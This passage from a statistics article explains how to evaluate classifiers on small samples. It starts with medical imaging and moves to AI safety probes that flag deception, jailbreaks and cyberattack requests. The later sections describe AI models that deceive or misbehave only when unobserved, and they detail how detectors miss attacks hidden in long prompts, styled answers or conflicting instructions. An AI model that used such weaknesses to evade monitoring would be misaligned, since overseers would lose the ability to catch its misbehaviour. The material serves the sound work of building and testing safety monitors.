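| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% of papers | 25% of papers |

The 86% figure for classification includes claims that are probably true, such as one with a 10% probability of being false, so it isn't the share of claims that are false. The share of papers with a more than 30% probability of a false claim is more worrying, because those papers give little reason to prefer the new method.

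The segmentation papers did better despite their smaller test sets, which had a median of 62 images compared with 500 for classification. A Dice score summarises many pixels, so it carries more information about each image than a classifier's answer, which is only right or wrong. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that supporting a lead of 0.01 would take at least 4,000 test images in a classification study and about 620 in a segmentation study.

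The assumed agreement between methods is the weakest part of the calculation. Two classifiers with accuracies of 95% and 94% must both be right on at least 89% of cases, so the assumed 67% is impossible. For such pairs, the researchers used the nearest possible value, 89%, which implies that the two classifiers never fail on the same case. Real classifiers often fail on the same difficult cases, so this exaggerates the uncertainty. The researchers also checked their results with assumed agreements of 47% and 83%, but this makes no difference for this pair because both values are also below 89%.

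Their main conclusion probably holds despite this objection. A lead of 0.01 on 500 images is a net gain of five images, and the probability of a false claim exceeds 5% even if the classifiers disagree on only nine. The calculation may understate this probability for some papers, because it treats images as independent when several may come from one patient, and it does not correct for choosing the best of several versions. It also excludes papers that used only cross-validation, so it gives no direct estimate for studies like the one on tinnitus.

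### High accuracies from small test sets

*Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) shows how easily a small study can report a high accuracy for a weak classifier. The data came from a 2018 competition in which 49 teams tried to recognise depression from brain scans of 2,240 people. The teams reached 60% to 65% accuracy on a large independent test set, whereas many smaller studies had reported 80% or more.

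From these data, Flint and colleagues took 934 people with depression and 934 without, and trained a linear support vector machine, which was 61% accurate. They then drew random samples of 4 to 150 people, 1,000 samples of each size, and ran leave-one-out cross-validation on each sample. In two further experiments, they varied only the training set or only the test set.

| Experiment | 20 people: range and standard deviation | 100 people: range and standard deviation |
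|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out on the small sample | 10% to 95%, 15 points | 35% to 81%, 6 points |
| Training on the small sample, testing on 300 others | 32% to 69%, 7.1 points | 51% to 70%, 3.0 points |
| Training once on 1,254 people, testing on the small sample | 35% to 95%, 10 points | 51% to 79%, 4 points |

No classifier trained on a small sample exceeded 70% accuracy when tested on 300 people. Very high accuracies appeared only on small test sets, and even random guessing produced the same pattern. The results were similar with 48 other combinations of classifier and preprocessing.

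In leave-one-out cross-validation, 13% of the samples of 20 people gave an accuracy of at least 70%, compared with 2% of the samples of 100. For the classifier trained once, Flint and colleagues report 30% for samples of 20 and 13% for samples of 100. This last figure is hard to reconcile with their other results, because with a standard deviation of 4 points around 61%, only about 2% of samples would reach 70%.

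### Why published accuracy falls as samples grow

Flint and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found negative correlations between sample size and accuracy: −0.34 for schizophrenia, −0.32 for depression, and −0.43 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). *Brain disease research based on functional magnetic resonance imaging data* describes the same trend in studies of Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia. This seems odd, since more training data should improve a classifier's accuracy, or at least not reduce it.

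Chance can explain the trend only if low results go unpublished. Small test sets produce more very high accuracies, but also more very low ones, so the average across all studies stays the same. Suppose every classifier is truly 61% accurate and journals accept small studies only if they report at least 70%. Published studies with 20 test cases would report an average of 74%. A study with thousands of cases would report about 61%, and journals might accept it because of its size.

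*The diagnostic performance of machine learning*, a meta-analysis of depression studies, provides some evidence of such selection. It notes that the articles it covers did not present negative results. The reviewers added a second round of selection by keeping the best result when an article tested several combinations of models on the same data.

Mistakes in the analysis can produce the same trend. Vabalas and colleagues showed that selecting features or settings on test data inflates accuracy most in small samples. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, a review, reports that researchers often selected features on the full dataset before cross-validation. Combining studies does not remove the problem. Van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) raised it in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*,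 a response to a meta-analysis that had concluded that brain scans predict the outcome of depression treatment better than clinical data do.

Larger studies may also include more varied patients. A small study often recruits people of similar age at one hospital and applies strict entry criteria, while a large one combines several hospitals, scanners and forms of a disease. The small study's reported accuracy could then be correct for its own patients but too high for others.

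Flint and colleagues doubt that recruiting unusually similar patients explains their results, because their small samples were random draws from the full dataset. They showed that chance can produce very high accuracies even when patients are not unusually similar. But a random sample is on average as varied as the dataset it comes from, so their experiment could not measure the effect of selective recruitment.

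Varied data can also raise accuracy. *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* reports a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of about 62% on 5,365 people from many sites. When the researchers adjusted the data for differences between sites, balanced accuracy fell to about 52%, close to chance. The classifiers may have recognised sites that had recruited more patients than controls, although the adjustment could also have removed real signs of depression.

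Two further tests and a reanalysis would help to separate the explanations, which predict different changes in a small study's high accuracy:

| Explanation | Same classifier on many new patients from the original hospital | Same classifier at other hospitals | Original data reanalysed without leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance and selective publication | Falls | Falls by about the same amount | No systematic change |
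| Leakage or choosing by test score | Falls | Falls by about the same amount | Falls |
| More varied patients elsewhere | Stays about the same | Falls | No systematic change |

Published studies rarely provide these results. Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026) reviewed 264 studies in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, and only 20 had tested a classifier on data from a different cohort, site or dataset. They could compare internal and external performance in ten studies, and external performance was lower in eight. All the explanations predict such a drop, so it can't be used to distinguish between them. A test on new patients from the original hospital would be more informative.

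### What small studies can still contribute

There is good reason to run and publish a small study of a rare disease, even though its interval will be wide, because it may be the only evidence available. Some diseases have too few patients within reach of any one hospital, so researchers who study them can object that requiring 500 or 1,000 patients would stop their work.

Small studies can detect very large effects. Suppose one finished classifier is right for 27 of 30 new patients and another for 17. They made 3 and 13 errors, so they disagree on 10 to 16 patients. McNemar's test gives P = 0.002 for 10 disagreements and P = 0.02 for 16, so the difference is significant however many errors they share, though its size is still uncertain.

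They can also test a specific finding from earlier work. *Cross-Omic Comparative Analysis Identifies Transcriptomic Signatures and Exploratory Gene Set-Level Signals* is about sporadic Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a rare and fatal brain disease. The researchers identified patterns of gene activity in one group of people and checked them in an independent group. They had only an internal validation group for two other kinds of molecular data, which gives weaker support.

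A modest aim also makes a small study more credible. *Histopathology-correlated evaluation of magnetic resonance spectroscopy for high-grade glioma prediction*, a small brain-tumour study, aimed to find whether clinical and imaging data contained information beyond the radiologist's reading, rather than to build a classifier for hospitals. The researchers repeated all the preprocessing inside each leave-one-out step.

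Several small studies become more useful if researchers share each patient's true diagnosis and both classifiers' predictions. Suppose five hospitals test the same two finished classifiers on new patients, and at each hospital only A is correct for five patients and only B is correct for two. Each hospital's P value is 0.45. Pooling the patients changes the counts to 25 and 10 and gives a P value of 0.017. Readers could not calculate this from the classifiers' accuracies at each hospital alone. The pooled result applies to patients like those at the five hospitals, and it could hide differences between the hospitals.

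Hospitals that can't share patient data because of privacy rules can share the trained classifier instead. Flint and colleagues recommend that researchers keep a promising classifier trained on a few people and have others test it on many. In their data, accuracy stopped improving after about 30 training cases, although they expect more complex classifiers to need more.

Rarity does not justify every small study. Depression is common, and Song and colleagues cite an estimate that 15% of people have experienced tinnitus. Samples in these fields are small because scanning and recruitment are expensive, and hospitals can share that cost by testing the same classifiers on their own patients.

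## Comparing safety detectors trained on few examples

Safety detectors are classifiers that flag deception, misuse or dangerous actions. Developers use them to catch misbehaviour by AI systems. Because such misbehaviour is rare, a developer may have thousands of harmless conversations for training a detector but only three or ten confirmed harmful ones.

### How a probe works

Many safety detectors are probes, small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model already computes internally as it processes text, so a probe adds almost no computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to flag conversations that could lead to significant harm. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models given the same task, with roughly a millionth of the computation.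 *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which led Google to use such probes in its Gemini models.

The simplest type is the linear probe. To train one, a developer takes these steps:

1. Collect texts and label each one harmful (positive) or harmless (negative).
2. Run each text through the language model and record the activations at one layer. Every token (a word or part of a word) yields a long list of numbers.
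3. Average the lists over all the tokens, which gives one list of numbers, x, for each text.
4. Fit a logistic regression. It gives each number a weight and adds up the results to produce a score, s = w·x + b. The fitting procedure chooses w and b so that 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) is close to 1 for harmful texts and close to 0 for harmless ones, with a penalty for large weights.
5. Choose a threshold, and flag new texts that score above it.

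A perfect score on the training data is no evidence that a probe works. By Cover's theorem, which Yousef (2019) cites in *Assessment of Multiple-Biomarker Classifiers*, a linear boundary on many measurements can perfectly separate almost any labelling of the data, even a random one, until there are about twice as many cases as measurements. The largest model in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) has 5,376 activations per token, so reaching that point would take more than 10,000 texts, unless the activations vary in far fewer than 5,376 directions.

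### Training with one to ten positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, give two reasons why harmful examples may be scarce. Safety training may have made misbehaviour rare, or the model may misbehave only when it expects nobody to notice. To prepare for the second situation, they asked whether many harmless examples could make up for having so few harmful ones.

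Tyagi and Heimersheim used two stand-in tasks with plenty of labelled data. In the first, they trained probes on the language model Gemma-2-9b to detect spam emails. In the second, they trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect dishonest answers in MASK, a benchmark in which a model answers a factual question under a neutral prompt and then again under pressure to lie. They tried 13 kinds of probe, including linear ones, and trained each on 1 to 150 positive examples. They repeated the training with 10 random seeds, which also changed the split between training and test data.

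They compared balanced training, which used equal numbers of positives and negatives, with imbalanced training, which used 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for dishonesty. The table shows how much better imbalanced training did, averaged over the five kinds of probe with the highest AUROC. The last column is for the detection rate at a threshold where 1% of harmless cases trigger a false alarm (the next section covers such thresholds).

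| Test data | Positives in training | Gain in AUROC | Gain in detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | 1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | 0.007 | 4.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | 0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

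Extra negatives raised the AUROC when positives were very scarce, but made little difference once there were 50 or more. A calculation for one basic probe, the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations, shows why. If activations have variance σ² in some direction, this difference has variance σ²/n₊ + σ²/n₋ for n₊ positives and n₋ negatives. With three of each, that is 0.67σ². With three positives and 1,750 negatives it is 0.33σ², the same as with six of each. With 100 of each it is only 0.02σ², so there is little noise left to remove. For this probe, adding unlimited negatives to a balanced set reduces the variance only as much as doubling the set would. A logistic regression can gain more, because it can also use the negatives to learn which directions ordinary text varies in.

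Tyagi and Heimersheim also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, write additional spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised the AUROC of the best five probes by 0.026 and the detection rate by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the real emails. Over all 13 kinds of probe, tripling the positives worked best. Ten or twenty times as many positives generally made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real emails, although one kind kept improving. Some of the generated emails were very similar, so the probes may have begun to fit GPT-4o-mini's writing style.

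Probes on larger models usually needed fewer positives. That comparison used the Qwen3 family of models and five seeds, and the trend had exceptions.

### Whether the probes were reliable

Tyagi and Heimersheim call the probes reliable in their title, but the results in the text are averages. A developer with three confirmed cases has one training set and gets one probe, so an average over ten draws is reassuring only if the draws give similar results. Tyagi and Heimersheim give no standard error or interval with the average gains. They also conclude only that it "may be possible" to train useful probes this way, which is a more modest claim than the title's.

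The choice of probes could also have raised the reported gains. Tyagi and Heimersheim picked the five kinds with the highest AUROC over the same range, 1 to 10 positives, for which they report the gains. They set aside no validation data in the main experiments, so the ranking seems to come from the test results. If they ranked the probes after imbalanced training, kinds that happened to do well with it were more likely to be in the top five, which would inflate the gain. If they ranked them by an average over both types of training, the effect would be small. In either case, a developer with three positives could not have worked out which five of the 13 kinds to use. The choice matters because the attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, had a lower AUROC with imbalanced training.

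The test cases were probably easier than real ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the language model classified correctly and questions that it answered correctly when it was not pressured to lie. This filter is reasonable for testing whether a probe detects dishonesty rather than ignorance, but it removes spam that the model does not recognise, which a deployed detector also has to deal with.

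Above all, the test sets contained far more positives than the training sets. They were half positive, and measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% takes at least about 100 negatives, so they probably held 100 or more positives. A developer with only three real positives has at most three to test on, and fewer if any are used for training. The experiment shows that a probe trained on a few positives can be good, but not that a developer with only those positives could tell whether their probe was good.

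### Why extra harmless cases barely help in testing

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, derived the usual standard error for the AUROC. For a true AUROC of θ, with n₊ positives and n₋ negatives in the test set, it is

√{[θ(1 − θ) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₊n₋)}.

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. If scores in both classes follow exponential distributions, Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ), so the formula needs only θ and the number of examples in each class. In Hanley and McNeil's worked example, one reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal, for signs of disease. The AUROC was 0.893, with a standard error of 0.032.

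For an AUROC of 0.90, the formula gives these standard errors:

| Positives in the test set | 100 negatives | 1,000 negatives | 10,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.120 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 30 | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 300 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

The numbers hardly change from left to right because the AUROC is an average over the positives. Each positive contributes the share of negatives that score below it. More negatives make each share more precise, but with ten positives the AUROC is still an average of only ten shares. As the number of negatives grows, the standard error approaches √[(Q₂ − θ²)/n₊], which is 0.065 for ten positives.

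With ten positives, the 95% interval would run from 0.77 to 1.03. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the normal approximation is inaccurate here, as it was for an accuracy of 19 out of 20. The standard error also depends on the assumed distributions. If the scores in both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, ten positives and 1,000 negatives would give a standard error of 0.048 instead of 0.065, which is still about as large as the gains that Tyagi and Heimersheim report.

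Testing two detectors on the same cases makes the comparison more precise through pairing, as it did with McNemar's test. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to estimate r, the correlation between two AUROCs measured on the same patients. The standard error of the difference is then √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B). With r = 0.5 and equal standard errors, this equals the standard error for one detector, so ten positives give an interval of about ±0.13 around the difference. Detecting a true difference of 0.05 with 80% power would take about 134 positives, or about 54 if r were 0.8, even with unlimited negatives.

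A developer with ten harmful examples could therefore follow Tyagi and Heimersheim's advice and add 1,750 negatives to the training set, but could not use those ten examples to check whether adding them had helped.

### Measuring training noise and test noise separately

In version 1 of the running example, the hospital only had to account for the choice of test patients, because its classifiers were already trained. Anyone comparing two training methods that use three positive examples also has to account for the choice of those three. *Machine Learning Construction* (2019) distinguishes three quantities: the AUROC of the detector trained on one particular training set, the average of this AUROC over all training sets of the same size, and its variance over those sets.

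Yousef argues that researchers have neglected the variance from the training set because of a result in a standard textbook by Fukunaga. According to that result, this variance shrinks with the square of the number of training cases, so the test set soon becomes the main source of variance. But Fukunaga assumed normally distributed data and a classifier close to the best possible one. Neither assumption is safe with thousands of measurements and few cases, and Yousef reports that the training set contributed more variance than the test set in an analysis of competing classifiers.

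Developers sometimes object that only the test cases matter because their classifier is frozen. Yousef replies that they will almost certainly collect more data and retrain it, and its performance may then fall well outside an interval that accounts only for variation in the test cases. This is a good reply for a detector that developers update regularly, but the narrower interval is right for one that stays fixed.

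A comparison of detectors A and B can measure both parts of the noise:

1. Set aside test cases that no training run will use, and keep all the variations of one user task or conversation together. *Machine Learning Assessment* (2019) mentions that some regulators require such a test set, which developers may use only once.
2. Draw many small training sets from the remaining data, for example 100 sets with three positives and 1,000 negatives each.
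3. Train A and B on every set, including any tuning, and score all the resulting detectors on the same test cases.
4. Calculate the difference in AUROC for each training set. The standard deviation of these differences, divided by the square root of the number of sets, is the training part of the standard error.
5. For each test positive, find the share of negatives that score below it under A and under B, and average the difference over all the training sets. The standard deviation between positives, divided by the square root of their number, is most of the test part. The negatives add a smaller part that the developer can calculate in the same way.

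The reason for separating the parts is that they shrink for different reasons. With R training sets and T test cases, the variance of the average difference has the form

σ²_train/R + σ²_test/T + σ²_both/(RT).

The last term arises because some detectors happen to suit particular test cases. Steps 4 and 5 both include it, so adding the squares of the two parts gives a total slightly too large, which is safer than too small.

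Suppose the difference between A and B varies with a standard deviation of 0.06 from one training set to the next. Let the test set have 1,000 negatives, the AUROCs be about 0.90, and r be 0.5. Leaving out the last term, the standard errors are:

| Training sets | Positives in the test set | Training part | Test part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.019 | 0.065 | 0.068 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.006 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
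| 10 | 100 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.006 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

Going from 10 to 100 training sets barely reduces the standard error when the test set has only ten positives. With a total standard error of 0.028, as in the third row, gains of 0.045 and 0.055 would be of borderline statistical significance. Tyagi and Heimersheim's averages are probably somewhat less variable than this, because they cover five kinds of probe and several training-set sizes, and the results on the two tasks agree.

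The standard deviation of 0.06 is itself useful to a developer who will train only once. If A's average advantage were 0.05 and the differences were normally distributed, A would be better on about 80% of training sets.

#### What an error bar over seeds leaves out

Many papers on probes train each probe several times with different seeds and calculate an error bar from the spread in results. This leaves out the variation from the choice of test cases, because all the runs share the same ones. In the fourth row of the table, such an error bar would be 28% as wide as it should be.

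McKenzie and colleagues based the error bars in their main comparison of probes on three training runs with different seeds. One of their six test sets has 86 medical conversations, half of them positive. For an AUROC of 0.90 on that set, the standard error from sampling the test examples would be about 0.035 by Hanley and McNeil's formula, however closely the three runs agreed.

Kramár and colleagues used 100 seeds for each kind of probe and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. They then resampled the seeds to estimate how often one kind would beat another. Their selected probe beat the simple linear probes in every resample, and the difference is large. The best kinds were about equal, with one beating another in 48% or 51% of resamples. They say that naming a winner would require more seeds or a larger evaluation set.

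Some of their test sets were small. Every false-alarm rate they report for harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity is a multiple of 1/61, so that set probably held 61 conversations. Their selected probe wrongly flagged seven of these (11.5%), and an older kind of probe flagged two (3.3%). Even if the selected probe also flagged both of the older probe's two, so that all five discordant cases favoured the older probe, McNemar's test would give P = 0.06. Running more seeds could not settle this comparison, because it would not add test conversations.

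#### Training sets from a small pool

Step 2 of the design works only if the pool of positives is large. When a developer draws training sets of ten from a pool of 20, two sets share five positives on average, so the detectors resemble each other more than detectors trained on new positives would. For a probe based on average activations, the variance between sets is on average only 1 − k/P of its true value, where k is the number of positives in a set and P is the number in the pool. This fraction is half for sets of ten from 20 and one sixth for sets of ten from 12. If the test cases come from the same pool, they overlap too, and the developer needs something like the corrected t-test.

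The full design therefore needs hundreds of positive examples, so researchers run it on spam. A developer with three real cases of misbehaviour has to assume that whichever detector does better when trained on three spam emails will also do better when trained on those cases.

### What more examples of the same kind cannot repair

All the calculations so far assume that the labels are right and that the test cases resemble those the detector will be used on. If these assumptions fail, a larger sample makes the estimates more precise but does not remove the resulting bias.

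#### Uncertain labels

Labels for deception are particularly doubtful. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need. The dangerous kind is strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an example that way, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Smith and colleagues describe three common ambiguities:

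- The behaviour may be a trained reflex. Researchers have, for example, trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, and it probably does so without trying to make Alice believe anything.
- The model may be playing a role. Researchers often tell a model to act as a deceptive character, because its usual persona rarely deceives. Smith and colleagues raise this objection to examples from MASK, the source of Tyagi and Heimersheim's dishonest answers.
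- The prompt may have changed what the model believes, in which case a false answer could be sincere.

Researchers can work around these problems, for instance by detecting any statement the model believes to be false, or by taking labels from the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Smith and colleagues consider such methods valuable but insufficient.

Suppose 30% of the examples labelled deceptive contain no deception, and a perfect detector scores them like honest ones. Its measured AUROC would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, however many examples were used. A detector that responded to whatever all the examples labelled deceptive have in common would score higher than the perfect detector.

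Kumar told models either to answer factual questions honestly or to lie, and trained probes to tell the two situations apart. In 29% to 41% of the examples where the models were told to lie, they answered correctly anyway. The probes scored an AUROC of at least 0.998 both on these examples and on those where the models lied. The probes were therefore detecting the instruction to deceive, or perhaps an intention it produced, rather than the lie itself.

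#### Clues that do not carry over

Each of Kumar's datasets had 2,000 examples, so small samples don't explain the probes' failures elsewhere. On the largest model, the probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on MASK, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Probes also failed when the model answered in an unusual style, such as a pirate's. After training on four styles as well as plain answers, they reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on four other styles. Training on more plain answers probably wouldn't have fixed the problem.

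von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models that were playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Many of the probes failed to recognise the false statements. The researchers then built test sets that reverse a link usually found in training data. In one, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it, so a probe that has learned to detect disobedience gives the wrong result. Every one of the eight failed at least one of these tests. A probe trained on data that included such conflicts passed all of them.

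Prompt length can matter as much as content. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a simple linear probe missed 14% of short requests for help with cyberattacks but 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. The probe they selected, also trained only on shorter prompts, missed 9% of the short requests and 3% of the attacks in long prompts. It did better because it combined the scores of individual tokens differently.

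#### One detector or several

Deception may also be too varied for a single probe to detect. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on pairs of examples in which a model states the same fact under an honest instruction and a deceptive one. Such pairs are easy to produce in any number. Among 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 71% of the variance in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%.

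They then compared three ways of choosing the instructions, using ten deception datasets:

| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain over the standard instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 | – |
| One general probe, chosen on separate validation data | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| The best probe for each dataset, chosen from those aimed at particular types of deception | 0.797 | 0.108 |

Natarajan and colleagues picked the matched probes after seeing the results on the evaluation data, so selection may account for part of the 0.108 gain. They call the result a post-hoc ceiling. The best-of-many formula would give a gain of about 0.036 from luck alone if all 16 deception-specific probes were equally good, each dataset had 100 deceptive and 100 honest responses, and the AUROCs had a correlation of 0.7.

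The figure for the general probe, by contrast, may be too low. Its validation data came from only three of the ten datasets, with 25 deceptive and 25 honest responses from each. With 25 responses of each kind, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.046, so the chosen probe may well not have been the best general one. The real gap between one general probe and several matched ones is therefore probably smaller than 0.076.

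A check with split data suggests that much of the matching is real. Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on one half of each dataset and ranked all the probes on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of the splits, compared with about 6% expected by chance. For this check they report ranks but not the gain in AUROC on the second half, which would have been a fairer estimate than 0.108.

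They also tested whether matching works when a developer knows the type of deception in advance, using artificial datasets for 16 types. The matched probe beat the standard one on 12 of them, which could be chance (sign test, P = 0.08). It was among the three best probes for its own type in eight cases, compared with about three expected by chance. Almost a third of the average gain of 0.108 comes from one MASK dataset, where the standard probe's AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing, and the matched probe's was 0.697.

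#### Numerical differences between runs

The same trained probe can give different answers on the same text, because a language model's activations depend slightly on how many texts the computer processes together and how it rounds numbers. Khatri (2026) measured this effect in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* with 768 probes on three language models, using film reviews and text-message spam.

Probes that read only the user's prompt were very stable. Changing the settings altered 0.076% of their verdicts, and accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 points. For probes that read the 20th token of the model's reply, 2.8% of verdicts changed, mostly because the rounding led the model to write a different reply. Where the replies diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched.

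The average AUROC changed by at most 0.0005, far less than the standard error from any test set in this section. Increases and decreases were about equally common and cancelled out. Khatri used easy tasks and did not measure how much the probes would change with a new training seed. He expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they work at low false-alarm rates and on harder cases.

In a paired comparison, however, a few changed verdicts can affect the result. If detectors A and B disagree on 22 of 100 cases, split 14 to 8, four changed verdicts could make the split 14 to 4 and lower the exact P value from 0.29 to 0.03. Developers can avoid this by saving the replies and activations from one run and testing both detectors on them.

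## Setting and checking an alarm threshold with few examples

A deployed detector raises an alarm when a conversation's score is above a threshold. The alarm may stop an AI agent or send the conversation to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer. Harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones, so the false-alarm rate has to be low. If a service handles a million harmless conversations and 100 harmful ones a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means 10,000 false alarms a day. Even if the detector caught all 100 harmful conversations, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

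### What the AUROC leaves out

The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would flag a third or half of all harmless cases. Detectors with the same AUROC can therefore perform very differently at a low false-alarm rate, as three invented sets of scores show:

| Scores | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes normally distributed with equal spread | 0.90 | 30% | 57% |
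| A tenth of harmless cases score above every harmful case, the rest below | 0.90 | 0% | 0% |
| 60% of harmful cases score above every harmless case, the rest look harmless | 0.80 | 60% | 62% |

The last detector has the lowest AUROC but would be the best choice at either false-alarm rate.

Real detectors show similar gaps. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations in the test data at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best language model they tried caught 55%. They conclude that neither would be good enough alone if false alarms directly affected users, though a probe could be used as a first filter at a higher false-alarm rate.

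In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. One detector had an AUROC of 0.942 against jailbreaks that add a suffix to the harmful request. It caught 11% of these attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. The attacks had nearly identical scores, just below those of the highest-scoring harmless prompts, much like the second row of the table.

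### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

One way to aim for a 5% false-alarm rate is to score harmless cases held out from training, called the calibration set, and choose the threshold that 5% of them exceed. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each. About half of the thresholds had a true false-alarm rate above 5%, because the calibration set is about as likely to underestimate the rate as to overestimate it.

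A developer who wants more certainty has to choose a stricter threshold. Let a be the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and d the acceptable probability of exceeding it. The strictest threshold that m harmless cases can support is their highest score. Its true false-alarm rate is above a only if none of the m cases falls among the top-scoring share a of all harmless cases. Each case misses that group with probability 1 − a, so all m miss it with probability (1 − a)^m. Keeping this probability at or below d requires

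m ≥ log(d) / log(1 − a).

With fewer cases, this method can't certify any finite threshold. The developer then has to abstain, setting no threshold and making no claim about the detector's alarms. A detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, whatever its quality.

The middle column of the table gives the minimum for d = 0.05. The last column is for a weaker guarantee, explained below.

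| False-alarm limit | Cases needed to keep the limit with 95% confidence | Cases needed to keep the limit on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

The minimum is roughly 3/a, which is 60 healthy patients for a 5% limit and 300 for a 1% limit. The hospital in the running example has 80, so it could certify the 5% limit but not the 1% limit, if none of those patients were used for training.

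Larger samples allow a lower threshold, which catches more harmful cases. Suppose the threshold is the r-th highest calibration score. Its true false-alarm rate is above a only if fewer than r calibration cases fall in the top share a, and the number that do follows a binomial distribution. The developer picks the largest r for which the probability of r − 1 or fewer is at most d. For a 5% limit and d = 0.05, this gives:

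| Harmless calibration cases | Threshold | Share of calibration cases above it | True false-alarm rate, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest score | 0% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 2nd highest | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 372 | 12th highest | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 39th highest | 3.8% | 3.9% |

With few calibration cases, the certified threshold is much higher than the false-alarm limit requires, so the detector misses harmful cases. The rule works for any score distribution, but the calibration cases must be independent and come from the same population as future harmless cases. If scores can tie, the alarm should sound only for scores strictly above the threshold.

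*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of guarantee with one that holds only on average over many possible calibration sets. The second needs about a third as many cases. But with 19 cases and a 5% limit, the true rate has a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of exceeding the limit. Someone who calibrates hundreds of detectors might accept that risk, but a developer who calibrates only one probably wouldn't.

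Assuming a distribution is another way to avoid the minimum sample size. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, discuss a dataset of 181 lung-cancer patients, only 31 of whom have the rarer type, mesothelioma. Certifying that a classifier misses at most 5% of mesothelioma patients would require 59 of them for calibration alone. They instead assume that the measurements are normally distributed in both groups and calculate the threshold from the estimated means and covariances. This method has no minimum sample size, but its guarantee depends on how well the assumption holds. When the error limit is low, the threshold depends on the extremes of the distribution, which are hard to check with 31 patients.

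### Repeated chances to raise an alarm

An AI agent may take dozens of steps on one task, and the detector may score each of them. If the detector scores n steps of a harmless task, and each score independently has probability p of raising a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5%, this is 23% over five steps, 40% over ten, and 64% over twenty.

The steps of one task are rarely independent, so a developer cannot work out the rate per task from the rate per step alone, however many steps they have measured. If a detector flags 5% of steps and each task has ten steps, the share of tasks flagged can range from 5%, when it always flags all the steps of a task together, to 50%, when it never flags two steps of the same task.

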